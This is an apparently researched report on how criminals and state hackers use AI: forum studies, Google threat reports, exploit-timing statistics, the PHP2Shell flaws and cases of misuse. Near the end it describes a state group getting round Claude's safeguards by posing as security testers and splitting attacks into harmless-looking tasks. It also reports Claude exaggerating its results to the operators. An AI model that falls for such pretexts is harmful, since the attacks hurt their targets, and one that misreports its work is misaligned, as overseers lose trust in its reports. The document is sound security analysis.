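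If customers want the commercial model, a seller can skip the criminal chatbot and just sell access. Programs connect to a commercial model using an API key, a long password that identifies the account to charge. Google describes a thriving black market in stolen keys, many of them taken from badly secured open-source AI tools. The key's owner pays for whatever the thief's customers use. In March 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP tampered with LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects other software to models from many companies. Google's May 2026 edition warned that the attack could expose large numbers of AI keys.

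State hackers want cheap and anonymous access too. Google reported that one group linked to China had tried to automate the registration of premium accounts, and that another was pooling accounts from several AI companies. Banning one account in such a pool does little damage, and the pool also makes it harder to see that many requests come from the same people.

On the forums that Hughes and colleagues read, members resell accounts on all the main chatbot platforms and ask for help getting round bans. Many just want a cheap premium account because they keep hitting usage limits. Since January 2026, the team has also seen many more fraudsters selling Claude access they don't have.

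Google's reports give no prices for any of this, and the 2023 prices are too old to be a guide. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking prices, which could show whether safeguards work. In 2023, for example, one forum member offered to make fake nude images of real people for $1 each, or 90 for $75. Customers would have no reason to pay if a free mainstream image generator made them, so a falling price could mean safeguards were failing.

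### Amateurs on the open forums

Hughes and colleagues released the first version of their study in March 2026 and later extended it. They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, using terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it). They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Not all of these are about AI, because the search terms also included "model" and "prompt", which have many other uses.

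The team could not read that many threads closely, so it selected 3,203. It took 300 at random, spread across forums and dates, and another 300 from across computer-generated topic groups. An open-weight language model picked the remaining 2,603 by searching for discussion of AI coding and hacking. Two researchers then read the selected threads and sorted them by theme, and one of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

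About a fifth of the threads that the language model picked were irrelevant. The rest were long, detailed conversations about AI coding. The team found that these alone would have given a wholly misleading picture of the forums, because the random threads showed that other uses of AI were far more common than coding.

The main use up to the end of 2025 was in bulk schemes that earn very little per item. Forum members used chatbots to fill websites with articles for advertising money, write e-books on fashionable subjects, run social media accounts and keep up conversations in romance scams. These schemes often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. Most had been heavily automated before ChatGPT existed, so AI fitted into a business that people already knew how to run. Forum members still had to edit the text heavily, partly to stop search engines from recognising it as AI-generated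 and ranking it lower.

AI also took business from the same people. Operators of advertising websites complained that Google's AI summaries were reducing their traffic. Some romance scammers thought they were losing victims because lonely people could now talk to chatbots instead.

Novices got little help from AI. Members with some programming experience said it saved them time, but warned that a beginner wouldn't know what to ask for or notice when the code was wrong. Beginners also had less need for AI because they could rent a ready-made service to knock a website offline, or use one of the many finished scripts that circulate for free. The team found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware. Many of the success stories were about members' legitimate jobs and hobbies, so the same person could be both an adversarial and an ordinary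 user.

Thread counts alone can't show whether criminals have taken up a use of AI. Discussion of criminal chatbots fell after early 2024, which the researchers took as fading interest. Discussion of automated article-writing also fell after an early peak, but the researchers suggest this happened because the methods worked and people no longer needed to ask about them. Both readings are reasonable, since forum members complained about the chatbots and reported successes with the articles, but they depend on the researchers' judgement of what people wrote.

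Hughes and colleagues were surprised by how much safeguards seemed to matter. After late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks for mainstream models were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Jailbreaks for downloaded open-weight models keep working, because nobody updates the copy, but members found those models slower and less capable. The team concludes that even a safeguard that people can get round may add enough trouble and expense to stop them from building a large business on doing so. This is plausible, although the evidence comes mainly from complaints, and a member with a reliable jailbreak would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

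The later version of the study extended the sample to 10 July 2026 and brought the total to 175,290 threads. This added about 77,000 threads in seven months, roughly four times the earlier monthly rate. The study does not explain the increase, which could reflect growing interest in AI or a change in which threads the collection captured.

The main change came in January 2026, when forum members began using Claude for coding in large numbers, at about the same time as the software industry. They used it overwhelmingly for ordinary programming, such as building the website for an illegal business, and beginners still complained that they got nothing useful from it. Members used AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, mostly for dull administrative work and running fake accounts.

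Generative AI does not seem to have made forum members rich. People would announce that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complain that they couldn't make money from it, and freelance programmers reported falling prices. In a typical thread about members' finances, some said they supplemented their fraud income with low-paid manual work.

The evidence for 2026 is weaker than for the earlier years. The team read 575 threads from the extended sample, but a language model had picked 548 of them using the method that had overrepresented AI coding the first time. These threads alone could therefore exaggerate how far coding tools had spread. However, the number of threads that mention Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026, which supports the finding.

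As far as the study can show, the surge in coding came at the same time on the forums as in industry. It should have come earlier on the forums if criminals were quicker than businesses to see what a new tool is good for. The comparison is approximate because the team did not measure what share of forum members or software firms had adopted the tools.

### Fraudsters on Dread

A second forum study looks at which kinds of criminal discuss AI. Dread is a large discussion site, organised like Reddit, that people reach through the anonymity network Tor. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine of its communities, dating from February 2018 to January 2026. They arranged the communities into six stages of a fraud:

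1. *Capability*: hacking tools and technical skills.
2. *Acquisition*: stolen card numbers and other data.
3. *Technique*: methods of fraud, such as abusing refunds.
4. *Identity*: forged documents.
5. *Execution*: using the data and documents against a bank.
6. *Extraction*: laundering the money.

They then searched for 32 AI-related terms, including the names of chatbots and words such as "deepfake". Only 1,102 posts and comments (0.3 per cent) contained any of them. The monthly number rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release, but 62 per cent of all mentions were in the hacking community. ChatGPT was the most frequent term, with 375 matches, while WormGPT, FraudGPT and similar products had 109 combined.

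The last two stages had no AI mentions before ChatGPT. The first mention in the banking community came in May 2024, 18 months after the release, and the first in the money-laundering community came in February 2025, 27 months after it. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that these delays could give defenders an early warning, because a new tool would show up among hackers long before it reached people who attack banks.

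These delays are based on very few messages, three about banking and five about laundering. Suppose each mention was equally likely to fall at any time in the 38 months between ChatGPT's release and the end of the data. The chance that all three banking mentions would fall in the last 20 months is (20/38)³, or about 15 per cent, so the 18-month delay could easily be luck. The chance that all five laundering mentions would fall in the last 11 months is (11/38)⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. Luck is a poor explanation for that delay, but only if the five mentions were independent. All five were comments, and most of them could have come from people replying to each other in one conversation.

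A longer delay in talking about AI also doesn't necessarily mean a longer delay in using it. Sundriyal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the people who carry out frauds and launder the money were slow to adopt AI, had little use for it or just didn't discuss it on a semi-public forum. Launderers, at least, plausibly had little use for it, because they need bank accounts, cryptocurrency services and people willing to move cash, which a chatbot can't supply.

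### State and professional groups

Google's Threat Intelligence Group sees a different set of people, because it can examine accounts that misuse Gemini and draws on the work of Mandiant, a Google company that organisations call in after a serious break-in. Its reports describe attackers moving from experimenting with generative AI to using it routinely in about a year.

In the November 2025 edition, Google described the first malware it had seen using a language model during a real operation. The Russian state group APT28 had used it against Ukraine that June. The malware prompted an open-weight model to write the commands for collecting documents from the victim's computer, which malware authors normally write in advance. Other programs in the report were still experiments. One prompted Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software would not recognise it, but the program could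 not yet break into anything.

By February 2026, Google was calling language models "essential tools" for government-backed groups, which used them for technical research, choosing targets and writing phishing messages. Google also connected some of this use to actual attacks. One group used Gemini to look for email addresses and account details, and soon afterwards sent phishing emails to all the accounts it had looked up. A group linked to China used Gemini several days a week, mostly to fix its code and do research, although Gemini refused requests that broke the rules. But Google had not yet seen state groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities" that would fundamentally change the threat.

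The May edition described use on an "industrial scale". Google saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test attacks on them, more than it could practically have done by hand. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm. The report also described the zero-day that Google believes criminals developed with AI. Even so, attackers most often used AI as everyone else does, to look things up and solve technical problems.

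Google made stronger claims in the autumn. According to *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026), Google said in its September report, *From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026), that criminals and state groups increasingly use AI to automate their attacks and carry them out on a larger scale. In November, the title of Google's *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026) claimed a further change.

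These reports are good evidence that particular groups use AI, because Google can often see what those groups asked for, but they are weaker evidence of how many groups use it. Google does not say how many groups it examined and found not to be using AI, so readers cannot calculate an adoption rate from its examples. Google also sells protection against the attacks it describes. Its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which accompanied the November report, introduced the shift to autonomous attacks and a Google security product in the same sentence.

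### Why the forums and the break-ins look so different

Hughes and colleagues advise policymakers not to panic, while Google describes attackers working at industrial scale. Both can be right because they studied different people. The Cambridge study covered forums that anyone can join, and the team says it could not see invitation-only groups or larger criminal organisations. Mandiant rarely has reason to investigate someone who fills a website with AI-written articles for $200 a week.

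Skilled groups also have little to gain from describing their methods in public. If a group posts a good method for AI-assisted hacking on a forum, rivals will copy it and security companies will start looking for it. State hackers have even less reason to post, since they draw a salary and don't need customers or a reputation on forums. Company investigations uncovered the best-known cases of AI-assisted hacking, including the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, and most of these cases involved states or state-linked groups.

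Hughes and colleagues reply that people on these forums who find something useful have usually ended up selling it, as a tool, a service or a tutorial. If AI had transformed hacking, someone should be selling the result by now, but the team found no serious products of that kind. This is a good argument about ordinary cybercriminals, who make much of their money by selling to one another. It is much weaker for a spy agency, or for a gang that earns more by using a method than it could by selling it. The team also acknowledges that some of the trade may have moved to Telegram and Discord.

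Part of the disagreement may come from timing. The Dread data end in January 2026 and the Cambridge data in July, but Google made its strongest claims in September and November. The two accounts were closer in February, when the periods still overlapped and Google had seen no breakthrough among criminals or states.

Google also uses a different standard from Hughes and colleagues at Cambridge. Google reports when a group uses AI, while Hughes and colleagues ask whether AI has changed how crime works as a business. If a gang used a chatbot every day to fix its code and translate its emails, but still stole the same amount of money from the same number of people, Google would count it as a user of AI and Hughes and colleagues would count it as evidence that little had changed.

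The forum study gives a reason to expect what Google reports. If AI mostly helps people who already know how to program, state groups and professional gangs should benefit before amateurs do. If AI gave attackers with few resources the reach of a state, as Townsend's headline warns, that would be a bigger change, because AI would have begun to replace skill. In the first half of 2026, beginners on the Cambridge forums were still complaining that AI did not replace skill.

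## Who reaches a software flaw first, attackers or defenders?

Some of the groups in Google's reports use AI to look for software flaws. Attackers and defenders were competing to find such flaws long before chatbots existed, and this competition is better documented than most kinds of misuse. Software makers date their fixes, security companies publish the first attack they know of, and a public catalogue gives each flaw a unique number.

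### The life of a flaw

A flaw begins with a programmer's mistake, such as failing to check the length a visitor gives for a message. The mistake may go unnoticed for years. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, fixed two flaws that let a stranger run commands on somebody else's server. Researchers at the security company Wiz said the faulty code was more than a decade old (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*).

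A defender who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the people who maintain the software, while an attacker keeps it secret and uses or sells it. Commercial surveillance vendors sell spying tools to governments and other customers. Charrier and colleagues attributed more of 2025's zero-days to these vendors than to traditional state espionage groups, which had not happened since Google began keeping track. They attributed nine to groups that were probably or certainly after money.

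After a defender reports a flaw, the maintainers need time to write and test a fix. While they work, more people learn about the flaw, and any of them could leak it.

Releasing a fix usually makes the flaw public, and it also helps attackers, who can compare the new version of the program with the old one, see which lines changed and work out what was wrong. They can then attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. WordPress, a popular program for running websites, released fixes for two serious flaws on 17 July 2026, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). WordPress is open source, so anyone could read the changes. Within days, several security companies had confirmed attacks, and code for carrying them out was publicly available, according to Tenable's *wp2shell (CVE-2026-63030, CVE-2026-60137)*.

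Somebody then has to install the fix on every affected machine, and often another company has to act first. An Android phone's manufacturer, for example, may need to prepare its own update. Google (2023) reviewed the zero-days of 2022 and concluded that fixes took so long to arrive on Android that publicly known flaws worked much like zero-days. An attacker could get most of the benefit of a secret flaw by reading public announcements.

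### How long flaws stay secret

Nobody can survey secret flaws directly, but two older studies found ways to estimate how long they last.

Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used records of when files appeared on 11 million computers to look for past attacks on publicly known flaws. If a malicious file that exploited a flaw appeared before the flaw was disclosed, somebody had been using the flaw as a zero-day. They found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had previously known were used in zero-day attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure.

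Attackers had discovered these flaws long before the public did, but had used them against relatively few targets. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. The study doesn't show how often attackers find flaws first, because it included only flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. It also missed attacks that didn't leave behind a file later recognised as malicious.

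For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the research institute RAND studied more than 200 exploits from a private group that developed them. The underlying flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public in less than about 18 months, while another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Outsiders independently found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a stockpile within a year. At that rate, they would disclose roughly one flaw every two years from a stockpile of ten.

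The 5.7 per cent figure probably underestimates how often two people find the same flaw. If a spy agency found one of the group's flaws and also kept it secret, Ablon and Bogart would not have known. The exploits also came from a single group, whose members may have been good at finding flaws that others would miss.

Both studies predate AI that could search code for flaws. AI could make rediscovery more common, since two teams that run similar models on the same program may well find the same flaws. If so, flaws would stay secret for less time, which would hurt whoever has the largest stockpile of them.

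### The falling time to exploit

The best-known measure of who reaches a flaw first is *time to exploit*, from Google's Mandiant. It is the number of days from the release of a fix to the first known attack, and it is negative if the attack came first.

| Period | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| Up to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
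| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

The last two figures come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The 44-day figure comes from prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, and the others come from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. The SC Media headline is confusing because a zero-day is by definition a flaw that attackers use before the fix. Mandiant's average combines zero-days with *n-days*, which attackers first exploit after a fix is available.

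In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's yearly review, Kutscher (2026) took the latest figure to mean that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". The trend is probably real, but it has been measured less well than the table suggests.

Mandiant's averages cover uneven periods that overlap in 2021. Mandiant also removed 15 outliers from the 2023 average, according to prog.world, and including them would have raised it from five days to 47, above the 32 days for 2021–22. The fall in 2023 could still be genuine if Mandiant treated outliers the same way every year, but if it removed them only in 2023, the fall came from a change of method.

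The mean of 47 days is hard to reconcile with the other reported figures. Mandiant studied 138 exploited flaws from 2023, and only the 41 n-days could have positive times. Even if every zero-day counted as zero, those 41 would have to average 158 days to produce a mean of 47 for all 138. But CPO Magazine reports that attackers exploited 56 per cent of the n-days within a month and all but two within six months. Mandiant may have averaged over a smaller set of flaws, or prog.world, an unsigned summary, may have misreported the number. Prog.world also says attackers exploited 5 per cent of n-days within a day, while CPO Magazine says 12 per cent. Five of 41 is 12 per cent, so prog.world may have mistaken a count for a percentage. Kutscher doesn't explain how Mandiant treated outliers in its estimate for 2025.

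Exploitation also looks faster in recent years because late attacks have had less time to occur. A flaw disclosed in December 2025 had been public for only a few months when Mandiant published its estimate. If attackers first exploit that flaw in 2027, the average will not include the long wait. For the 2018 and 2019 figure, there was at least a year to discover late attacks on the older flaws.

Another error biases the figures in the opposite direction. Mandiant uses the first reported attack, and when a report gives only a vague date such as "mid-July", it assumes the latest plausible day. In every year, therefore, the actual first attacks almost certainly came earlier than the figures suggest.

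### What the average leaves out

Time to exploit covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 flaws recorded in 2026 by mid-November, and that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 per cent. A time to exploit of minus seven days therefore applies only to this small share, and doesn't show that attackers usually get to a flaw a week before its fix.

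Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that 72 per cent of the 2023 flaws with a public exploit or demonstration had no known attacks. Mandiant's analysts thought that difficulty and value to attackers mattered more than publicity. They compared two flaws that looked severe. One, in a payments add-on for WordPress, was easy to exploit automatically, so attacks began the day after an exploit was published. Attackers had to get past several layers of protection to exploit the other, in Fortinet network equipment, and attacks began almost three months after an exploit was published.

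A mean can also mislead about the flaws that attackers do exploit, because a few flaws exploited in secret for months can make it negative. Suppose attackers exploit seven flaws ten days after the fix and three flaws 47 days before it. The mean is (7 × 10 − 3 × 47) / 10, or about −7 days, although attackers exploited seven of the ten flaws only after the fix.

Mandiant's mean for 2023, five days after the fix, misleadingly suggests that attackers usually come after the fix. They exploited 97 of the 138 flaws, or 70 per cent, before a fix existed. The share of exploited flaws that were zero-days, meaning those exploited before a fix, is a better measure of who usually comes first. According to prog.world, that share rose from 62 per cent in 2021–22 to 70 per cent in 2023, a much smaller change than the mean's fall from 32 days to five.

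The number of zero-days has not kept rising. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 in 2025, fewer than the 100 in 2023, and describe the total as settling between 60 and 100 a year. These counts include only the zero-days that somebody detected. Google thinks it undercounts attacks on routers and firewalls, for example, because most of them cannot run the software that security teams use to spot intruders.

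Rapid7 (2026), a security company, measured the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. The median, which is less sensitive to a few extreme cases than a mean, fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025. Mandiant's figures moved in the same direction, but Rapid7's measure uses the date CISA confirmed an attack, which may be well after the attack itself. Rapid7 also counted 146 newly disclosed, high-severity flaws under attack, up from 71 a year earlier.

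Attackers often reach the most damaging flaws first. The three flaws that Mandiant saw most often in its 2025 investigations were all zero-days, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. In the Oracle case, criminals were stealing data by 9 August at the latest, weeks before a fix was available, and sent extortion demands in late September. The American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand security agencies found that most of the flaws exploited most frequently in 2023 began as zero-days, compared with fewer than half in 2022 (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*).

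But a flaw that starts as a zero-day remains useful to attackers after the fix arrives. At least two groups attacked Microsoft's SharePoint software before the fix in July 2025, and three more afterwards. The agencies Schneier quotes also found that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after its disclosure. Much of the harm therefore comes from flaws that defenders already know how to repair.

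### AI on both sides

Mandiant's mean time to exploit was falling well before attackers had useful AI, and had already halved by the time ChatGPT appeared. Kutscher did not think even the 2025 breaches were the direct result of AI, and blamed most of them on human and organisational failures. AI may explain part of what happened in 2026, but it can't explain the whole trend.

The clearest change in 2026 is that people are finding more flaws. VulnCheck counted more than 100,000, over twice the total for all of 2025, and credits AI for most of the increase. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and also credits language models, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

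Most of the flaws in these totals probably existed already, so the increase does not mean that software became twice as bad in a year. Finding them gives defenders a chance to remove them, but attackers can study each public fix, and system administrators have to install it. If attackers still exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws and the total has doubled, the number they exploit has roughly doubled too. Many flaws also remain unfixed after they are found, including a long list found by Anthropic's models.

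Attackers have also begun to use AI to find flaws. In the best-documented case, the zero-day from Google's May 2026 report, several criminal groups had planned to work together to exploit a flaw in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser. According to Google, the exploit was a short program that bypassed the tool's two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. The attacker still needed a valid password.

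Google has good evidence that AI wrote the program. It contained long, textbook-style explanations and an official-looking severity score that the model had apparently made up. A criminal writing by hand would have little reason to include either. Google doesn't think the criminals used Gemini.

The evidence that AI also *found* the flaw is weaker, although Google has high confidence that it helped. The tool's developer had written an exception into the code that contradicted the rule requiring a second proof of identity. Automatic testing tools would probably miss this because they mostly look for crashes and dangerous inputs, and the code ran as written. Language models are better at noticing that a program does not do what its author intended, so a model could plausibly have found the flaw. But an experienced person reading the code could also have noticed the contradiction and then asked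 a model to write the exploit.

Either way, the criminals knew of this flaw before the tool's maintainers did, and the maintainers learned of it from Google.

Other attackers are trying to get more out of the models they have, which people who test models call elicitation. Google saw some attackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude that supplies details of more than 85,000 real flaws reported to a Chinese website between 2010 and 2016. These examples may help a model recognise flaws it would otherwise overlook.

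Attackers do not need AI to reach a software flaw first. In April 2026, someone began probing for a flaw in cPanel, a program that web-hosting companies use to manage customers' sites. In *Field Notes*, MacDonald dates the earliest activity to 11 April, 17 days before cPanel's maker disclosed the flaw.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The PHP flaws, which researchers named PHP2Shell, show how defenders can find a flaw first and still face attacks before the fix. Wiz, which belongs to Google, said AI had played a major part in finding the flaws and combining them into a working attack. Wiz also said one researcher with AI did in a week what it estimated would once have taken an excellent team months. Nobody tested how long the work would take without AI.

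The researchers and the PHP maintainers had planned to disclose the flaws together with the fixes, but details leaked early.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 21 October | PHP releases emergency fixes after the leak, and more attempts follow |
| 22 October | Palo Alto Networks, a maker of firewalls, still has no fix for its own products |
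| 24 October | A researcher reports that attackers have run commands on decoy servers |
| 26 October | CISA confirms exploitation and gives government agencies three days to act |
| 30 October | Reporters describe the takeover of 25 firewall and management servers |
| 26 November | New reports of attacks on Palo Alto devices are still appearing |

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) cites Amazon's records of an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the fixes. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began only after the fixes were released. If the first attempt counts as an attack, the time to exploit was minus four days and PHP2Shell was a zero-day. But as far as the public record shows, defenders had discovered it before attackers did.

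This is a serious problem for using time to exploit as evidence that attackers find flaws first. The measure compares the date of the first attack with the date of the fix. It would be the same minus four days whether criminals had discovered the flaws themselves, bought them from a surveillance company or read a leaked message from the researchers.

Nobody has publicly established how the first attackers learned of the PHP flaws. At the rate Ablon and Bogart estimated, the chance that an outsider would independently find and disclose a particular flaw in a given month was about 1 in 200, so a leak looks much more likely than a coincidence. But if several teams were running powerful models on PHP's code that autumn, the old rate is a poor guide. Somebody could also have known about the flaws for years and begun using them more freely once the flaws were about to lose their value.

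Defenders also had trouble with the fix. According to InfoQ, administrators spent 21 October working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. PHP is often hidden inside other products. A day after PHP released its fixes, every version of Palo Alto's firewall software was vulnerable and had no fix, and Cisco and Fortinet were still checking theirs, according to Zorz (2026) in *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers*. Oracle was still adding products to its list on 26 October.

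For several days it was unclear whether attackers had broken into anything. Palo Alto's research team, Unit 42, linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws on 23 October, but withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in. The first solid evidence came from decoy servers, which researchers leave open to attack so they can watch what happens. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity saw attackers gain control of several of them. On 27 October there was still no sign of mass exploitation.

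Three days later, a suspected Chinese group had compromised 25 Palo Alto firewall and management servers, including several linked to the American government, according to Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*. Jones reports that the group had help from AI in combining the PHP flaws with another in Linux, the underlying operating system. The PHP flaws got the attackers in, and the Linux flaw gave them complete control. In late November, attackers were still using the same combination against devices whose management pages were exposed to the internet, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *Attackers chain two flaws against exposed Palo Alto firewall management interfaces* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site BleepingComputer.

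The attackers had much less success with ordinary websites. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that they had not compromised any WordPress sites by 30 October, although more than 22 million systems on the internet were potentially vulnerable. Wiz had shown that such an attack was possible, but getting it to work reliably on other people's servers was evidently harder. Some break-ins may not have become public, but a successful mass attack on WordPress would have been difficult to hide.

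In the PHP case, defenders were ahead at some stages and attackers at others. Defenders found the flaws, apparently before attackers did. Attackers tried to use them before defenders could release a fix, and a skilled group broke into firewalls. On the evidence so far, nobody managed the mass exploitation that many had feared.

### Flaws in software and abilities in models

Attackers' clearest lead is therefore in using a flaw before its victims have installed a fix. They often do this even when a defender discovered the flaw, because millions of machines then have to be updated and an attacker needs only one that hasn't been. There is much weaker evidence that attackers usually discover flaws first, though they sometimes do and can keep the discovery secret for years.

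Like a software flaw, an ability in an AI model can go unnoticed for a long time, and whoever finds it can keep it secret. Attackers may also learn what to look for when a developer announces a new safeguard, just as they can when a vendor releases a fix.

A software flaw is a mistake that maintainers can remove with little loss to users, but a model's ability to find flaws also makes it useful to defenders, so the developer can't simply delete it. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests or block them with a filter, but the ability usually remains, and a jailbreak may restore access to it.

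If people use the model through the developer's own service, the developer can change the safeguards for every user at once, whereas the maintainers of PHP have to wait for users to install an update.

A developer that has released an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but it cannot disable the copies people already have. PHP's maintainers cannot force anyone to update either, but people running old versions of PHP have good reason to install the fix because they are potential victims. Someone running an old copy of a model may be an attacker, who would keep it because it lacks the new safeguards.

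## Have users found abilities in AI models that developers had missed?

Users have found abilities that developers' tests had missed. In the best-documented example, from 2020, the users were curious players of a text game who meant no harm. In the best-known cases of misuse, the developer already knew roughly what its product could do but misjudged or tolerated what people would do with it. Developers have also discovered some dangerous abilities themselves, sometimes by accident.

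### Step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 and gave the first outside programmers access in June. In one of the paper's tests, the researchers showed the model some solved arithmetic problems and then asked it to solve a new one. GPT-3 got almost every two-digit addition right, but only about 29 per cent of two-digit multiplications.

In July 2020, early users of GPT-3 found a way to get better arithmetic from it. Some used it through AI Dungeon, an adventure game in which a language model writes what happens after each of the player's actions. The users wrote a conversation with a fictional character and had the character work through a problem one step at a time. GPT-3 then solved problems that it got wrong when people asked for only the answer.

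The trick works because a language model writes a little at a time, and everything it has written so far helps determine what comes next. To multiply 23 by 14 without writing out any steps, the model has to produce 322 immediately. If it first writes that 23 × 10 is 230 and 23 × 4 is 92, it only has to add those two numbers.

Google researchers published a related method in November 2021, and in January 2022 another Google team published the technique now called chain-of-thought prompting. The players had found it about 18 months earlier. Developers now train their leading models to reason this way before answering.

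OpenAI had tested this ability and got a low score because its test did not let the model write out its steps. DeepMind researchers had already trained a model to write out the steps for algebra problems in 2017, but the users discovered that GPT-3 could do this with no extra training. Somebody at OpenAI may have noticed the same thing privately, but there is no public record of it. The discovery also took persistence, and one experimenter wrote that they had nearly given up several times.

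Other early discoveries are harder to credit to either users or developers. In July 2020 the programmer Sharif Shameem showed that GPT-3 could write the code for a web page from a description such as five buttons in random colours. But at a Microsoft conference in May, OpenAI had demonstrated a different model that wrote code, so it was already exploring this kind of ability. The "Unreal Engine" trick for getting better pictures is a clearer case of users finding something first.

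None of these people seem to have been adversarial. There is no equally well-documented case of a criminal finding an ability that a developer had missed, although such a discovery could easily stay secret.

### Known abilities put to harmful use

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. The technology site Motherboard reported on the videos that December. The user had built the software from free machine-learning tools, including TensorFlow, which Google had released two years earlier. Google had no face-swapping product to test, but researchers had already published methods for altering faces in video, so the ability was not a secret. By early 2018 someone had packaged the technique as a free desktop program that took much less skill to use.

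The start-up ElevenLabs opened a test version of its voice-cloning service to the public on 23 January 2023. Within about a week, users of the anonymous forum 4chan had made recordings of celebrities' voices reading racist and violent text. ElevenLabs publicly acknowledged a growing number of misuse cases on 30 January and then limited voice cloning to paying customers. The company knew that its service could copy voices, since that was the product, but it seems to have underestimated how soon people would abuse it and released it with too few obstacles.

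The company xAI had much more warning about Grok. In August 2025 it launched an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting, which gave a reporter for The Verge a topless video of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. In late December, the social network X made it easy to edit other people's pictures with Grok. Users began asking for sexualised versions of photographs of women, and in some cases children, often in public replies to the person in the photograph. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, though some may not have shown real people. X restricted the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026 and announced further limits the following week. By then Grok's ability to make sexualised images of real people had been public for five months, so xAI had tolerated a known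 risk.

### The espionage campaign that used Claude

The closest case to the popular claim about attackers is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

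Human operators chose the targets. The group's software then divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators also got round Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences. Claude mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. The operators approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for a flaw to using it.

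Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and people did the rest, but it does not explain how it measured this. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The human share of the time spent on that job would be between 1 and 14 per cent, so the estimate probably reflects something other than hours. Anthropic also left out technical traces, such as the internet addresses the group used, that would have let outsiders investigate the attack.

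Claude often exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its work. Most of the tools it used were ordinary open-source programs for security testing. The group mainly contributed the software that connected those tools to Claude and kept the work going for days.

Whether Anthropic had missed an ability here depends on how narrowly one defines the ability. Anthropic had been giving Claude hacking exercises since February 2025, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and released the first version of Claude Code that same month. Early that year, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic had also shown that language models with purpose-built tools could break through simulated company networks. In June, Anthropic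 had identified an attacker who used Claude for hacking, though people directed that work much more closely.

Anthropic therefore knew that Claude could hack, but the spies seem to have been the first to show how much of a real campaign it could carry out. Anthropic had expected such abilities to grow but was struck by how quickly they did so at scale. Its account does not give a start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how long the group worked unnoticed. After noticing the campaign, Anthropic mapped it over ten days, banning accounts as it found them, and told the public after about two months.

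### How Anthropic found Mythos's skill with software flaws

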